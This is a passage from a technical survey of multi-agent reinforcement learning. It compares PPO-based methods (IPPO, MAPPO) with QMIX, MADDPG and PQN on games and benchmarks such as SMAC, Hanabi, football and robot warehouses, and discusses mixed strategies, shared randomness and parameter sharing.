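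*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of loss with exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is the expected return of the best possible opponent against the policy, with the opponent playing each role half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, it is 1 for any deterministic policy and 0 for choosing each move with equal probability. When exploitability is 0, the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

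QMIX is not designed for two-player zero-sum games because it assumes that all agents share one reward. If the two players were a QMIX team, their rewards would sum to zero for every joint action, and there would be nothing to learn. Deterministic policies are a weakness, however, when all the QMIX agents are on the same side and their opponent can adapt. For example, a StarCraft team that always attacks from the left would do worse against a human who noticed the pattern.

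MADDPG can handle conflicting interests. Its actors can represent uniform play in rock-paper-scissors with discrete actions and Gumbel-Softmax, but they cannot randomize over continuous actions. Some competitive tasks, however, do not require randomizing. In one of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, two agents try to reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks it is. The trained agents learned to cover both landmarks, so their positions hid the target without unpredictable moves. They reached it in 94.4% of trials, while an adversary also trained with MADDPG reached it in only 39.2%, less than it could expect from going straight to a landmark chosen at random.

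A deterministic rule can also be unpredictable if it depends on something the opponent cannot see. For example, a player can secretly roll a die and choose rock on 1 or 2, paper on 3 or 4, and scissors on 5 or 6. Similarly, a deterministic network could in principle play a mixed strategy if it received a private random number as an extra input. The training method would still have to push the network toward using that number to choose actions in the right proportions.

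### Policy ensembles

Lowe and colleagues noticed that competing agents tend to overfit to their opponents, learning strong replies that fail once the opponent changes. To counter this, they trained K versions of each agent's policy, called sub-policies. At the start of every episode, the algorithm picks one of each agent's sub-policies uniformly at random. Each sub-policy has its own replay buffer and learns from the episodes in which it acted. Since opponents also switch between sub-policies, each one has to do reasonably well against a range of behavior.

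They compared ensembles with single policies over 1,000 trials for each pairing. In keep-away, an adversary tries to occupy a landmark that the agent wants to reach. In physical deception, the task with the hidden target, two agents play against one adversary. In predator-prey, the adversary is the prey.

| Adversary's policy | Agents' policy | Keep-away: frames the adversary holds the goal | Physical deception: frames the adversary holds the goal | Predator-prey: collisions with the prey |
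|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Single | 7.94 | 4.25 | 0.201 |
| Single | Ensemble | 7.74 | 4.10 | 0.211 |
| Ensemble | Single | 8.35 | 5.55 | 0.125 |
| Ensemble | Ensemble | 8.11 | 4.44 | 0.170 |

Higher scores are better for the adversary in keep-away and physical deception, and lower scores are better in predator-prey. In every comparison, an ensemble helped the side that used it, but the gains varied widely. Against single-policy agents, an adversary with an ensemble held the goal 31% longer in physical deception and, as the prey in predator-prey, had 38% fewer collisions, but it gained only 5% in keep-away. Agents with an ensemble gained 5% or less against a single-policy adversary. The published table has no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

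An ensemble is a limited kind of mixed strategy in which each of the K sub-policies is always chosen with probability 1/K. In a one-round game of rock-paper-scissors, three sub-policies that each always play a different move would be optimal. With two sub-policies, the agent can at best mix two moves equally, and it loses an average of 0.5 a round to an opponent who knows this. With four, at least two must make the same move, and the average loss is at least 0.25. The sub-policies may also turn out to be nearly the same, and in a long episode an opponent could identify the active one from its first few moves. Lowe and colleagues designed ensembles to make policies robust, and their results support that purpose, but they did not test whether ensembles approach an equilibrium.

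### Does PPO find the right mixture?

PPO's policies can represent any mixture of discrete actions, but learning may not lead to the right one. Mixing has no advantage against a fixed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, the best response is always paper, and successful training will lead to that policy. For mixing to have an advantage, the opponent has to learn as well, which in practice often means self-play, where the algorithm trains against itself.

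Matching pennies, a game with only two actions, shows what can go wrong. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let x describe player 1's policy on a scale from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), with 0 for an even mixture, and let y do the same for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is then xy, and player 2's is −xy. If each player takes a small step of size c in the direction that raises its own payoff, the updates are

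x ← x + cy and y ← y − cx.

When player 2 favors heads, player 1 shifts toward heads. Player 2 then does better with tails and shifts that way, player 1 follows, and the cycle repeats. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + c² with every update, so the players spiral away from the 50/50 mixture even if they start close to it. Rudolph and colleagues note that in games like these, policy-gradient learning generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically.

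Regularization can stop the spiral. In reinforcement learning, it often takes the form of an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. We can imitate its effect near the even mixture with a pull of strength α toward zero:

x ← x + c(y − αx) and y ← y − c(x + αy).

Each update now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − cα)² + c². For c = 0.1 and α = 0.5 this is 0.9125, so the players move toward the equilibrium. If player 1 starts with 60% heads and player 2 with 50%, their distance from equilibrium is 0.2. After 100 updates it is about 0.33 without the pull and 0.002 with it.

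Regularizing policies toward uniform play can keep them from reaching the equilibrium. It leads to the equilibrium in matching pennies because that equilibrium is uniform. In a two-action game where good players should choose one action 80% of the time, constant regularization toward 50% makes them settle somewhere between 50% and 80%. Weaker regularization causes less of this error but also does less to stop the policies from cycling.

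Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) is a policy-gradient algorithm built around this idea. At each update, it chooses the new policy π that maximizes

expected value of the action − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old).

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The α term keeps the policy near a reference policy ρ, which may be uniform, and the last term keeps it near the previous policy, so that each update is small. Rudolph and colleagues observed that PPO has counterparts to all three parts, since it raises expected reward, usually has an entropy bonus, and limits the size of its updates. They suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had tuned it poorly, especially by using too little entropy regularization.

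To test this, they wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five two-player games. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are variants of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million information states, which are the situations that a player can tell apart. The study compared PPO, MMD and a third generic policy-gradient method, PPG, with four algorithms designed for such games:

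- NFSP, which learns best responses to an average of past policies;
- PSRO, which learns best responses to an equilibrium mixture of past policies;
- ESCHER, which builds on counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method for solving such games with tables;
- R-NaD, a less standard policy-gradient method based on regularization.

Every algorithm got 50 random variations of its settings in each game, with three runs per variation. The five best variations then got ten new runs each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps.

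The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually did worse. PSRO succeeded only occasionally, and ESCHER was not competitive in any of the games. In direct matches, the generic methods also beat or equaled the others.

This is good evidence that well-regularized PPO can learn policies that are hard to exploit. It is weaker evidence of how the algorithms rank, as Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the five games are alike, only one algorithm represented each older family, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. The generic methods may also have had an advantage, because their default entropy setting came from the earlier work on MMD, which had already been successful in two of these games.

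None of the five games has teams, so the results do not show how IPPO or MAPPO would do when a team faces an adaptive opponent. Users also can't expect settings from cooperative benchmarks to carry over to games against an opponent, because the strong entropy regularization that helps in those games would keep a cooperative team from reaching its best deterministic policy.

### Separate policies cannot coordinate their random choices

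A team facing an adversary has a problem that a single player does not. Suppose two guards protect a building with a north gate and a south gate. A burglar picks one gate, and it takes both guards to stop him, so the team earns 1 if both are at his gate and 0 otherwise. The burglar knows the guards' strategy but not the results of their random draws.

If the guards choose fixed gates, the burglar goes where they can't stop him, and the team earns 0. Suppose instead that the guards choose independently, the first picking north with probability p and the second with probability q. The burglar picks the gate with the lower chance of capture, so the team earns the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The smaller one is therefore at most 1/4, which the guards achieve by each tossing a fair coin.

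The guards can do better by sharing a single coin flip. Both go north on heads and south on tails, so the burglar meets both guards half the time wherever he goes.

| How the guards choose | Chance of stopping the burglar |
|---|---|
| Fixed gates | 0 |
| A separate coin for each guard | 1/4 |
| One shared coin | 1/2 |

When each guard flips its own coin, the guards waste half of the trials by going to different gates. IPPO and MAPPO have the same limit as MADDPG and FACMAC because each agent draws its own action, and a centralized critic in training does not remove that limit. Stochastic policies raise the guards' result from 0 to 1/4, but training cannot raise it further unless the guards share a source of randomness.

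von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the standard name for the best result a team can guarantee with independent draws. A team-maxmin equilibrium is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team, as Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, explain. They compared it with what a team can achieve when its members coordinate their draws. The guard game is the smallest of the examples in which they found the greatest possible loss. If there are n players including the adversary, and each has m actions, coordination can improve the result by a factor of up to mⁿ⁻². Five guards who must all be at the right one of two gates would succeed half the time with a shared coin, but only once in 32 attempts with separate ones.

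The average loss is much smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, 100 for each combination of team size and number of actions. For two teammates with many actions, coordination improved the result by only about 15%. The ratio of coordinated to uncoordinated results rose with the number of players but stayed close to 1 even with four teammates. However, random payoffs rarely make success depend on everyone choosing the same action, so a security team would probably lose more than these averages.

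Separate learners may also fall short of the team-maxmin result. If both guards always go south and the burglar always goes north, the team earns 0, but this is a Nash equilibrium because none of the three can gain by changing alone. Basilico and colleagues found a related weakness in a method that improves one teammate's strategy at a time. The method can end with none of the value the team could have guaranteed if it starts from fixed actions, but it ensures at least a fraction of that value if it starts from uniformly random strategies. This is a reason to keep policies random early in training.

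Coordinating the agents' random draws centrally means working with joint actions again, because a coordinated strategy assigns a probability to every joint action of the team. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the best coordinated strategy in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of teammates. Independent strategies take far less space to write down, but Basilico and colleagues note that finding the best combination of them is FNP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

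A shared coin is much easier to provide than a full table of probabilities. Before they start work, the guards could each receive the same secret list of coin tosses, one for every time step. They would then need only synchronized clocks, and each could follow a deterministic policy that takes the current toss as an input. Lowe and colleagues' ensembles contain a simple version of this, because teammates use the same sub-policy in each episode.

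Another of their tasks shows that agents can learn to use shared randomness. Alice has to send Bob one of two messages while Eve listens, and Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve does not know. When both sides learned with MADDPG, Bob recovered the message 96.5% of the time and Eve 52.1%, barely better than guessing. When Alice and Bob instead learned with DDPG, whose critics do not see the other agents' actions, Bob succeeded 65.3% of the time and Eve 64.3%, so the key gave Alice and Bob almost no advantage.

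## How do independent and centralized-critic PPO compare with them?

Stochastic policies give IPPO and MAPPO no advantage in principle over QMIX in a cooperative task, because some deterministic joint policy is always optimal. If they do better, it must be because of how they learn. IPPO and MAPPO use the same update and differ only in the critic's input. IPPO's critic takes what one agent observes, while MAPPO's takes information about the whole team.

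### One round of training

PPO alternates between collecting experience and learning from it. In Yu and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, eight copies of the game ran in parallel for 400 steps each, so each round of collection produced 3,200 time steps, or 86,400 individual actions for a team of 27. Each agent samples its actions from its current policy, so it explores without a separate mechanism. The algorithm records the probability of each sampled action.

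It then computes an advantage for each action, an estimate of how much better things went than the critic had predicted. The simplest estimate is δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h), but a single δ relies heavily on a critic that may be wrong. Adding up all the later rewards avoids this but brings in the luck of everything that happened afterward. Generalized advantage estimation is a compromise that adds later δs with shrinking weights:

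Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 11 steps. The warehouse robot's turn toward a requested shelf had a δ of 0.475. If the next two steps have δs of 0.2 and −0.1 and the batch ends there, the advantage of the turn is 0.475 + 0.9405 × 0.2 − 0.8845 × 0.1 ≈ 0.575.

The policy update makes actions with positive advantages more probable, within limits. For each action in the batch, let w be its probability under the policy now divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO adjusts the policy to raise the average of

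min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" holds w between the two limits and ε is often 0.2.

Suppose the robot had a 20% probability of turning when the update began, so w starts at 1. After a few gradient steps, the probability might be 23%, so w is 1.15 and the turn contributes 1.15 × 0.575 = 0.661. At 24%, w reaches 1.2 and the contribution reaches 0.69. Raising the probability further doesn't increase the contribution, so the sample's gradient becomes zero. If the advantage were −0.575, the gradient would become zero once the probability fell to 16%. Other samples might also lower the turn's probability to, say, 15% even though its advantage is positive. The minimum in the formula then selects the unclipped term, so this sample's gradient still raises the probability.

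The algorithm also trains the critic to predict the rewards that followed, and usually adds an entropy bonus to keep the policy from settling too early. It repeats these updates over several passes through the batch, called epochs, and then discards the batch.

Clipping seems to matter a great deal for teams. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed it from both the policy and the critic, IPPO did poorly on all six StarCraft maps they studied. Clipping the policy was essential, but clipping the critic helped only on some maps. Lowering the learning rate instead of clipping did not have the same effect. They argue that clipping prevents sudden large policy changes, which would otherwise disrupt every teammate's learning.

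### Why the critic needs no actions

MADDPG and FACMAC adjust an action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so their critics must take actions as input. PPO tries an action and compares the outcome with a prediction from its critic, V. The action affects this comparison through the observed reward and next situation, so V only has to estimate how good a situation is and never has to score a joint action.

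This simplicity makes the learning signal noisier. If robot B delivers a shelf just as robot A turns, A's turn gets a high advantage too. The effects of B's actions average out only over many samples.

Even without the actions, the critic's input isn't small. The table compares possible inputs using the SMAC observation and state sizes from earlier.

| Critic input | 5m_vs_6m | 27m_vs_30m |
|---|---|---|
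| One agent's observation (IPPO) | 55 | 285 |
| State provided by the environment | 98 | 1,170 |
| That state plus one agent's observation | 153 | 1,455 |
| All agents' observations | 275 | 7,695 |
| All agents' observations and actions (one MADDPG critic) | 335 | 8,667 |

On the larger map, the joint action makes up only 11% of the input to a MADDPG critic, so a MAPPO critic that takes all the observations is nearly as large. MAPPO saves more by sharing one critic among all agents and by using a compact state.

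IPPO's critic grows with the number of agents only if each agent's observation does. This happens on SMAC but not in the warehouse, where each robot observes a 3×3 patch regardless of how many other robots there are.

### What should the critic see?

The first study of IPPO on SMAC suggested that giving the critic more information could hurt performance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared their results after 10 million steps with another group's reported results for an early version of MAPPO. IPPO won 80% of battles on corridor and 60% on 6h_vs_8z, while MAPPO won 0% and 9%. When they gave their own critics the full state, performance fell substantially on several hard maps. They suggested this was because the state is larger than an agent's observation and may include information irrelevant to the task.

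Yu and colleagues later obtained median win rates of 100% and 88.3% on the same two maps with MAPPO. They had paid close attention to the critic's input, comparing four versions:

- all agents' observations joined into one long list;
- the state that the environment provides;
- that state plus the observation of the agent whose value the critic is estimating;
- the same combination with repeated features removed.

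The joined observations did worst, particularly on maps with many agents. On 27m_vs_30m, the list can describe the same enemy marine up to 27 times, each time relative to a different teammate, and the critic has to learn from examples that these numbers refer to one marine. The problem is less severe with five agents, where the list has only 275 numbers. The list also leaves out anything that no agent can see, which can include important facts. Even 7,695 inputs need only about 490,000 weights in a first layer of 64 units, so computation is not the main obstacle.

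Giving the critic the environment's state worked better but fell short on the harder maps. SMAC's state doesn't include which agent the critic is evaluating, what that agent can attack, or how far away its enemies are. Adding the agent's own observation supplied this information, and both versions that included it did well. Removing the repeated features helped further on only a few maps. An agent-specific input takes more computation, though, because the critic must run once per agent. On 27m_vs_30m, it processes 27 × 1,455 = 39,285 numbers per time step, instead of 1,170 if all agents share one value.

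Dead units caused another problem with the critic's input. When a marine dies, its own features become zero, but the rest of the state keeps changing. This happens in only about 20% of the steps in most maps, so the critic trains on few examples and predicts badly. Yu and colleagues replaced a dead agent's entire input with zeros and its agent number, so the critic had to learn only one average value for each dead agent. This worked significantly better than keeping the usual input or dropping those steps from training. They also rescaled the critic's targets using a running mean and standard deviation, which never hurt and often helped. The early MAPPO's failure is therefore weak evidence about what centralized critics can do.

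Hanabi, a cooperative card game, shows more clearly what extra information can add. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and must use a limited number of hints to build stacks of cards in order. The MAPPO and IPPO critics both received the usual observation, but only MAPPO's also received the player's own cards. The table gives average scores out of 25. VDN adds the agents' utilities, and SAD is a Q-learning method designed for Hanabi.

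| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | SAD | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.87 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 23.69 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.27 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 22.06 | 21.28 |

In Hanabi, IPPO matches MAPPO with two players but falls 2.29 points behind with five. A likely reason is that more teammates act between a player's turns, which makes outcomes harder to predict from one player's view. The amount of hidden information can't explain the trend, because MAPPO's critic gains fewer extra cards in larger games. Each player holds five cards in a game for two or three players and four in a larger game.

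SAD and VDN trained without global information, and Yu and colleagues took both methods' scores from an earlier paper. Part of MAPPO's lead over them therefore comes from its access to global information during training. But VDN beat IPPO with three or more players, so avoiding a joint action-value function did not by itself help with larger teams.

### StarCraft: a lead that depends on the version of QMIX

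For their main comparison, Yu and colleagues searched over as many settings for QMIX as for PPO and trained on all 23 SMAC maps. These are median win rates on some of the maps after up to 10 million steps, with the pruned critic input for MAPPO:

| Map | Agents | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 88.3% | 84.4% | 9.4% |
| corridor | 6 | 100% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
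| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25m | 25 | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |

QMIX did far worse than both PPO methods with 27 agents (bottom row), but it did even worse with only six agents on 6h_vs_8z, so team size cannot be the only cause. Large teams also don't always need a centralized critic. IPPO fell well behind MAPPO on 27m_vs_30m, but it won every battle on 25m and bane_vs_bane.

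The information given to the critic explains part of QMIX's result on 6h_vs_8z. When Yu and colleagues gave QMIX's mixing network all the agents' observations as well as the state, its win rate rose from 9.4% to 39.8%.

Exploration probably explains more. Yu and colleagues varied QMIX's learning rate and target network updates in their search, but they always reduced its share of random actions to 5% within 50,000 steps. Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX with longer exploration and other changes, and it did at least as well on this map and on 27m_vs_30m as MAPPO does in the table. PPO's large lead on these two maps was therefore over one version of QMIX.

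Another weakness of SMAC as a test is that policies can win often on some maps without seeing any unit. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the agent's number and the time step, so they could do little more than repeat a memorized sequence of actions. With MAPPO, these policies still won a large share of battles on 27m_vs_30m and did as well as normal policies on bane_vs_bane, but they failed completely on 6h_vs_8z and corridor. Success with many agents on some SMAC maps is therefore weak evidence that the agents can coordinate in response to what they see.

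SMACv2 makes memorization useless by randomizing unit types and starting positions in every battle. Ellis and colleagues trained teams of 5, 10 and 20 units for 10 million steps with three seeds, using Hu and colleagues' implementation of QMIX. The ranking changed:

- QMIX generally did better than MAPPO. Its lead was large in two scenarios, one of them with 20 units on each side. In the others, the final win rates were similar but QMIX learned from fewer steps.
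- MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so the centralized critic brought little benefit.
- When the two sides were equal in number, the win rates stayed about the same from 5 to 20 agents.

MAPPO was still improving at the end of training in several of the larger scenarios and might have overtaken QMIX with more data. But these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a factored joint action-value function stops working before the number of agents reaches 20.

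More recent StarCraft comparisons have no clear winner either. Most come from papers that introduce a new method and use PPO as a baseline, so they may have tuned PPO less carefully than their own algorithm. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found MAPPO and IPPO competitive on most of its SMAC tasks but weaker on some. MAPPO was also strong on two SMACv2 tasks, though the paper's own method, which estimates each agent's contribution more carefully, beat it significantly. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared MAPPO with value-based methods that remember successful episodes. On 3s_vs_5z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO learned slowly and its results varied widely. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO eventually won at least 88% of battles on all three maps, so PPO can learn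 these tasks, though the newer result suggests it learns them slowly.

### Football, warehouses and rare rewards

PPO's lead over QMIX was much larger in simulated football, where Yu and colleagues trained small teams to score against scripted opponents. Each agent observes the full game state, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm here. CDS, a value-based method built on QPLEX, gives agents an extra reward for behaving differently from each other.

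| Scenario | PPO | QMIX | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 88.0% | 8.1% | 76.6% |
| Easy counterattack | 87.8% | 16.0% | 63.3% |
| Hard counterattack | 77.4% | 3.2% | 58.4% |
| Corner kick | 65.5% | 16.1% | 3.8% |
| Pass and shoot | 94.9% | 8.1% | 94.2% |
| Run, pass and shoot | 76.8% | 8.1% | 62.4% |

QMIX failed with only a few agents, so the number of joint actions is a poor explanation for its failure. CDS also learns a factored joint action-value function, but did far better than QMIX in every scenario except corner kicks. CDS adds a reward that encourages exploration, which suggests that QMIX seldom found successful plays to learn from. The comparison may also favor PPO, because Yu and colleagues list the settings they searched for PPO in football, but list such a search for QMIX only on SMAC and the simpler particle tasks.

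Rewards are rare in the robot warehouse. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* compared nine algorithms there as part of a set of 25 tasks with 2 to 10 agents. The average returns were as follows:

| Warehouse | Robots | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Small | 4 | 27.0 | 19.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
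| Tiny | 4 | 49.4 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The centralized critic made no significant difference with two robots but a large difference with four, which can block each other in the narrow aisles. QMIX and MADDPG learned essentially nothing. But in most of the benchmark's other tasks, QMIX and VDN matched or beat every other method. MADDPG was one of the two weakest methods overall. The study attributes this to the approximate gradients that Gumbel-Softmax produces for discrete actions.

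The warehouse results in this benchmark are hard to interpret because the on-policy methods were given ten times as much data to allow for their lower efficiency, 40 million steps compared with 4 million for QMIX and MADDPG. QMIX might have needed more training. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* later gave every method 40 million steps in a harder version of the warehouse, and QMIX still earned at most 0.01, while MAPPO earned between 2.9 and 17.1. More data therefore did not fix QMIX's poor results, at least with its default settings. But QPLEX, which also factors the joint action-value function, averaged 11.7 in the tiny warehouse with four robots, although its runs varied widely.

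The same study tested a foraging game in which agents must gather around food and pick it up together. The best possible return is 1. With three agents on an 8×8 grid, QMIX earned 0.94 and MAPPO 0.64. With eight agents on a 25×25 grid, QMIX earned 0.02 and MAPPO 0.41. The agents also had to search a much larger area in the second test, so these results don't separate the effect of team size from that of grid size. In that test, a simpler actor-critic method with the same kind of critic as MAPPO, but without PPO's clipping or repeated passes over the data, earned 0.52. On Cooperative Pong, which has two agents and uses images as observations, QMIX earned 199.6 and MAPPO 13.2.

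PPO also depends on receiving rewards often enough. On the StarCraft map 3m, where three marines fight three others, IPPO wins every battle with the usual rewards for damage. When *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) rewarded agents only for reaching a goal, IPPO never succeeded on this map. PPO had nonetheless become the usual choice for the warehouse by 2026. *Coordination Matters*, for example, tests MAPPO and IPPO there, but uses QMIX and VDN only in other environments.

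### Q-learning without old data

Researchers can now run the simulator and the learning algorithm together on one graphics card, which generates new experience very quickly. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) introduced a library of environments that run this way, including SMAX, a simplified version of SMAC that does not need the StarCraft game. The paper compared PPO with Q-learning methods on SMAX, a cooking game and particle tasks. PPO scored clearly higher overall and took 10 minutes per run on SMAX, compared with an hour for QMIX.

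The main practical problem for QMIX in this setting was its replay buffer, which uses memory needed for thousands of simulated games. Rutherford and colleagues therefore left out Hanabi and the two SMAX maps with more than ten units, so the comparison has no results for large teams.

Learning a joint action-value function doesn't require a replay buffer, however. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduces PQN, a version of Q-learning without a replay buffer or target network. PQN runs many copies of the environment in parallel, learns from the latest steps and then discards them, much as PPO does. To keep learning stable without a buffer or target network, it uses layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network.

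Gallici and colleagues adapted PQN for teams by combining it with VDN's sum of utilities. This method outperformed MAPPO and QMIX on nine SMAX maps and learned to coordinate in the hardest scenarios in about 10 minutes. In two-player Hanabi, it reached an average of 24 points with significantly fewer samples than MAPPO. They also note that with 20 or more agents, a replay buffer can fill the memory of a typical 10-gigabyte graphics card, a problem PQN avoids.

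PQN with VDN learns a joint action-value function, chooses actions deterministically once exploration ends, and still trains about as fast as PPO. Much of PPO's running-time advantage over QMIX therefore comes from using fresh, parallel data. Old data slows training even with a single agent. When Gallici and colleagues added a standard replay buffer of a million steps to PQN on Atari games, it reached the same final performance but took about six times as long.

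### What PPO pays for fresh data

PPO needs new experience for each round of training. A run of 10 million steps with 3,200 steps per batch has 3,125 rounds. In Hanabi, Yu and colleagues collected 100,000 steps per round and trained for up to 10 billion steps.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, QMIX made one update on 32 stored episodes after each new episode, so each episode was used in about 32 updates on average before it left the buffer. PPO used each sample 5 to 15 times. The timing differed more than the number of uses, because QMIX spread them over the next 5,000 episodes while PPO made all of them immediately. QMIX can therefore keep learning from a rare success long after PPO has discarded it.

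Training PPO for more epochs on each batch of data can hurt its performance. On SMAC, MAPPO performed well with 5 or 10 epochs but consistently learned worse policies with 15, especially on MMM2 and corridor. Yu and colleagues suggest using at most 10 epochs on difficult tasks, whereas tens of epochs are common in single-agent control tasks.

They think more passes change each agent's policy too much at once, which makes the environment less stable for its teammates. The way clipping works supports this concern, because it limits each agent's update separately, while the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. If all 27 agents make their chosen actions 1.2 times as likely, the limit when ε = 0.2, the joint action becomes 1.2²⁷ ≈ 137 times as likely. With five agents, the factor is only 2.5. Lowering ε to 0.05 reduces the factor for 27 agents to 3.7. The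 limit may not have to be that tight in practice, since Yu and colleagues used ε = 0.2 with only five epochs on 27m_vs_30m. Across maps, a small ε gave steadier results but sometimes slowed learning, and values of at least 0.2 often led to worse policies.

PPO also needs large batches to average out the noise in its advantage estimates. MAPPO's final performance was poor below a critical batch size, which varied between tasks. Above that size, larger batches could waste data without improving performance. Splitting a batch into smaller parts for separate updates also hurt performance. MAPPO did best on 22 of 23 maps when it used the whole batch at once, and it failed on every map selected for a test of splitting the batch into four.

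These demands matter most when data is limited. Yu and colleagues also compared the methods after the smaller number of steps used in an earlier study. At that point, QMIX won 82.8% of battles on MMM2, compared with 51.6% for MAPPO and 26.6% for IPPO. Both PPO methods caught up with further training. On 3s_vs_5z, however, MAPPO learned faster than QMIX, winning 98.4% of battles at the earlier point, compared with 56.2% for QMIX.

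Whether PPO trains faster in practice depends on how quickly new data arrives. In the extended benchmark, where all methods trained for the same number of steps, MAPPO took an average of 12 hours in the warehouse and QMIX took 46. On the image-based tasks, MAPPO took 82 hours and QMIX took 40.

Simulator speeds vary even more. With random actions, Rutherford and colleagues measured 27 steps per second on 27m_vs_30m in one copy of the original StarCraft environment, and 190,000 per second across 10,000 parallel copies of their own version. Ten million steps would take over four days at the first speed and less than a minute at the second, not counting learning time. A team of physical robots can't be sped up nearly as much, so an algorithm that discards its data after each round would take much longer to train there.

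## What does sharing one network among all agents gain and lose?

PPO throws its data away after each round, so it helps if every network learns as much as possible from a round. Parameter sharing trains one network on all agents' experience. In Yu and colleagues' StarCraft runs, a round lasts 3,200 time steps, so a team of ten gives one shared policy 32,000 decisions to train on, while separate policies would get 3,200 each.

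Sharing also reduces the number of parameters. On 27m_vs_30m, a policy with 285 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 36 outputs has 24,640 weights, while 27 separate networks would have 665,280. The shared network usually also receives the agent's number as a one-hot vector of 27 inputs, which adds 27 × 64 = 1,728 weights. Apart from these, the parameter count depends on the size of an observation, not the number of agents.

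A shared network makes "independent" PPO much less independent in training, because each update averages PPO's clipped objective over all the agents' decisions. Training therefore requires collecting every agent's data, and each agent's policy changes because of what happened to the others. Only the critic's input and the choice of actions remain local. Researchers use "independent" just as loosely outside PPO. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents train one Q-network from one replay buffer, and only an agent number distinguishes them.

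### StarCraft with and without sharing

To measure the gain, Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO on ten SMAC maps with a separate actor and critic for each agent. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a third version, a shared network that receives no agent number. These are median win rates over six seeds on seven of the maps:

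| Map | Agents | Shared, with agent number | Shared, no number | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 89.1% | 35.3% | 44.4% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 88.3% | 79.9% | 11.4% |
| corridor | 6 | 100% | 92.6% | 82.2% |
| 3s5z | 8 | 96.9% | 95.2% | 80.4% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 96.9% | 86.5% | 78.4% |
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6% | 92.3% | 13.0% |

Agents with separate networks score almost as well as agents sharing one on 1c3s5z, but nearly 78 percentage points lower on MMM2. Fu and colleagues suspect that separate networks do badly in large teams because there are too many parameters to train. But map difficulty predicts the loss better than team size here, since the nine-agent team on 1c3s5z lost less than a point while the six-agent team on 6h_vs_8z lost 77. Sharing can also help agents that differ from each other, as the MMM2 team mixes three kinds of unit,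 one of which heals the others.

Part of the gap may come from batch size. Yu and colleagues point out that pooling the agents' data makes the actual batch grow with the number of agents, and MAPPO does poorly when its batches are too small. On MMM2, each separate network received a tenth as much data as the shared one. A run with ten times as many steps per round would show whether separate networks only need more data, but collecting that much would take too long with a slow simulator.

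The agent number matters most on 5m_vs_6m, where it raises the win rate from 35.3% to 89.1%. The five marines are identical but presumably still need different jobs, such as drawing fire or finishing off a weakened enemy. Without the number, the shared network did worse than separate networks on this map, even with five times the data.

Fu and colleagues found that separate networks matched or beat a shared network that took agent numbers as input in five of six simulated football scenarios. The separate networks led by 10 to 13 points in three of them. The teams were small, and each player received its own reward for progress, which gives a separate network a clearer signal than one reward for the whole team.

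### One policy for a thousand buildings

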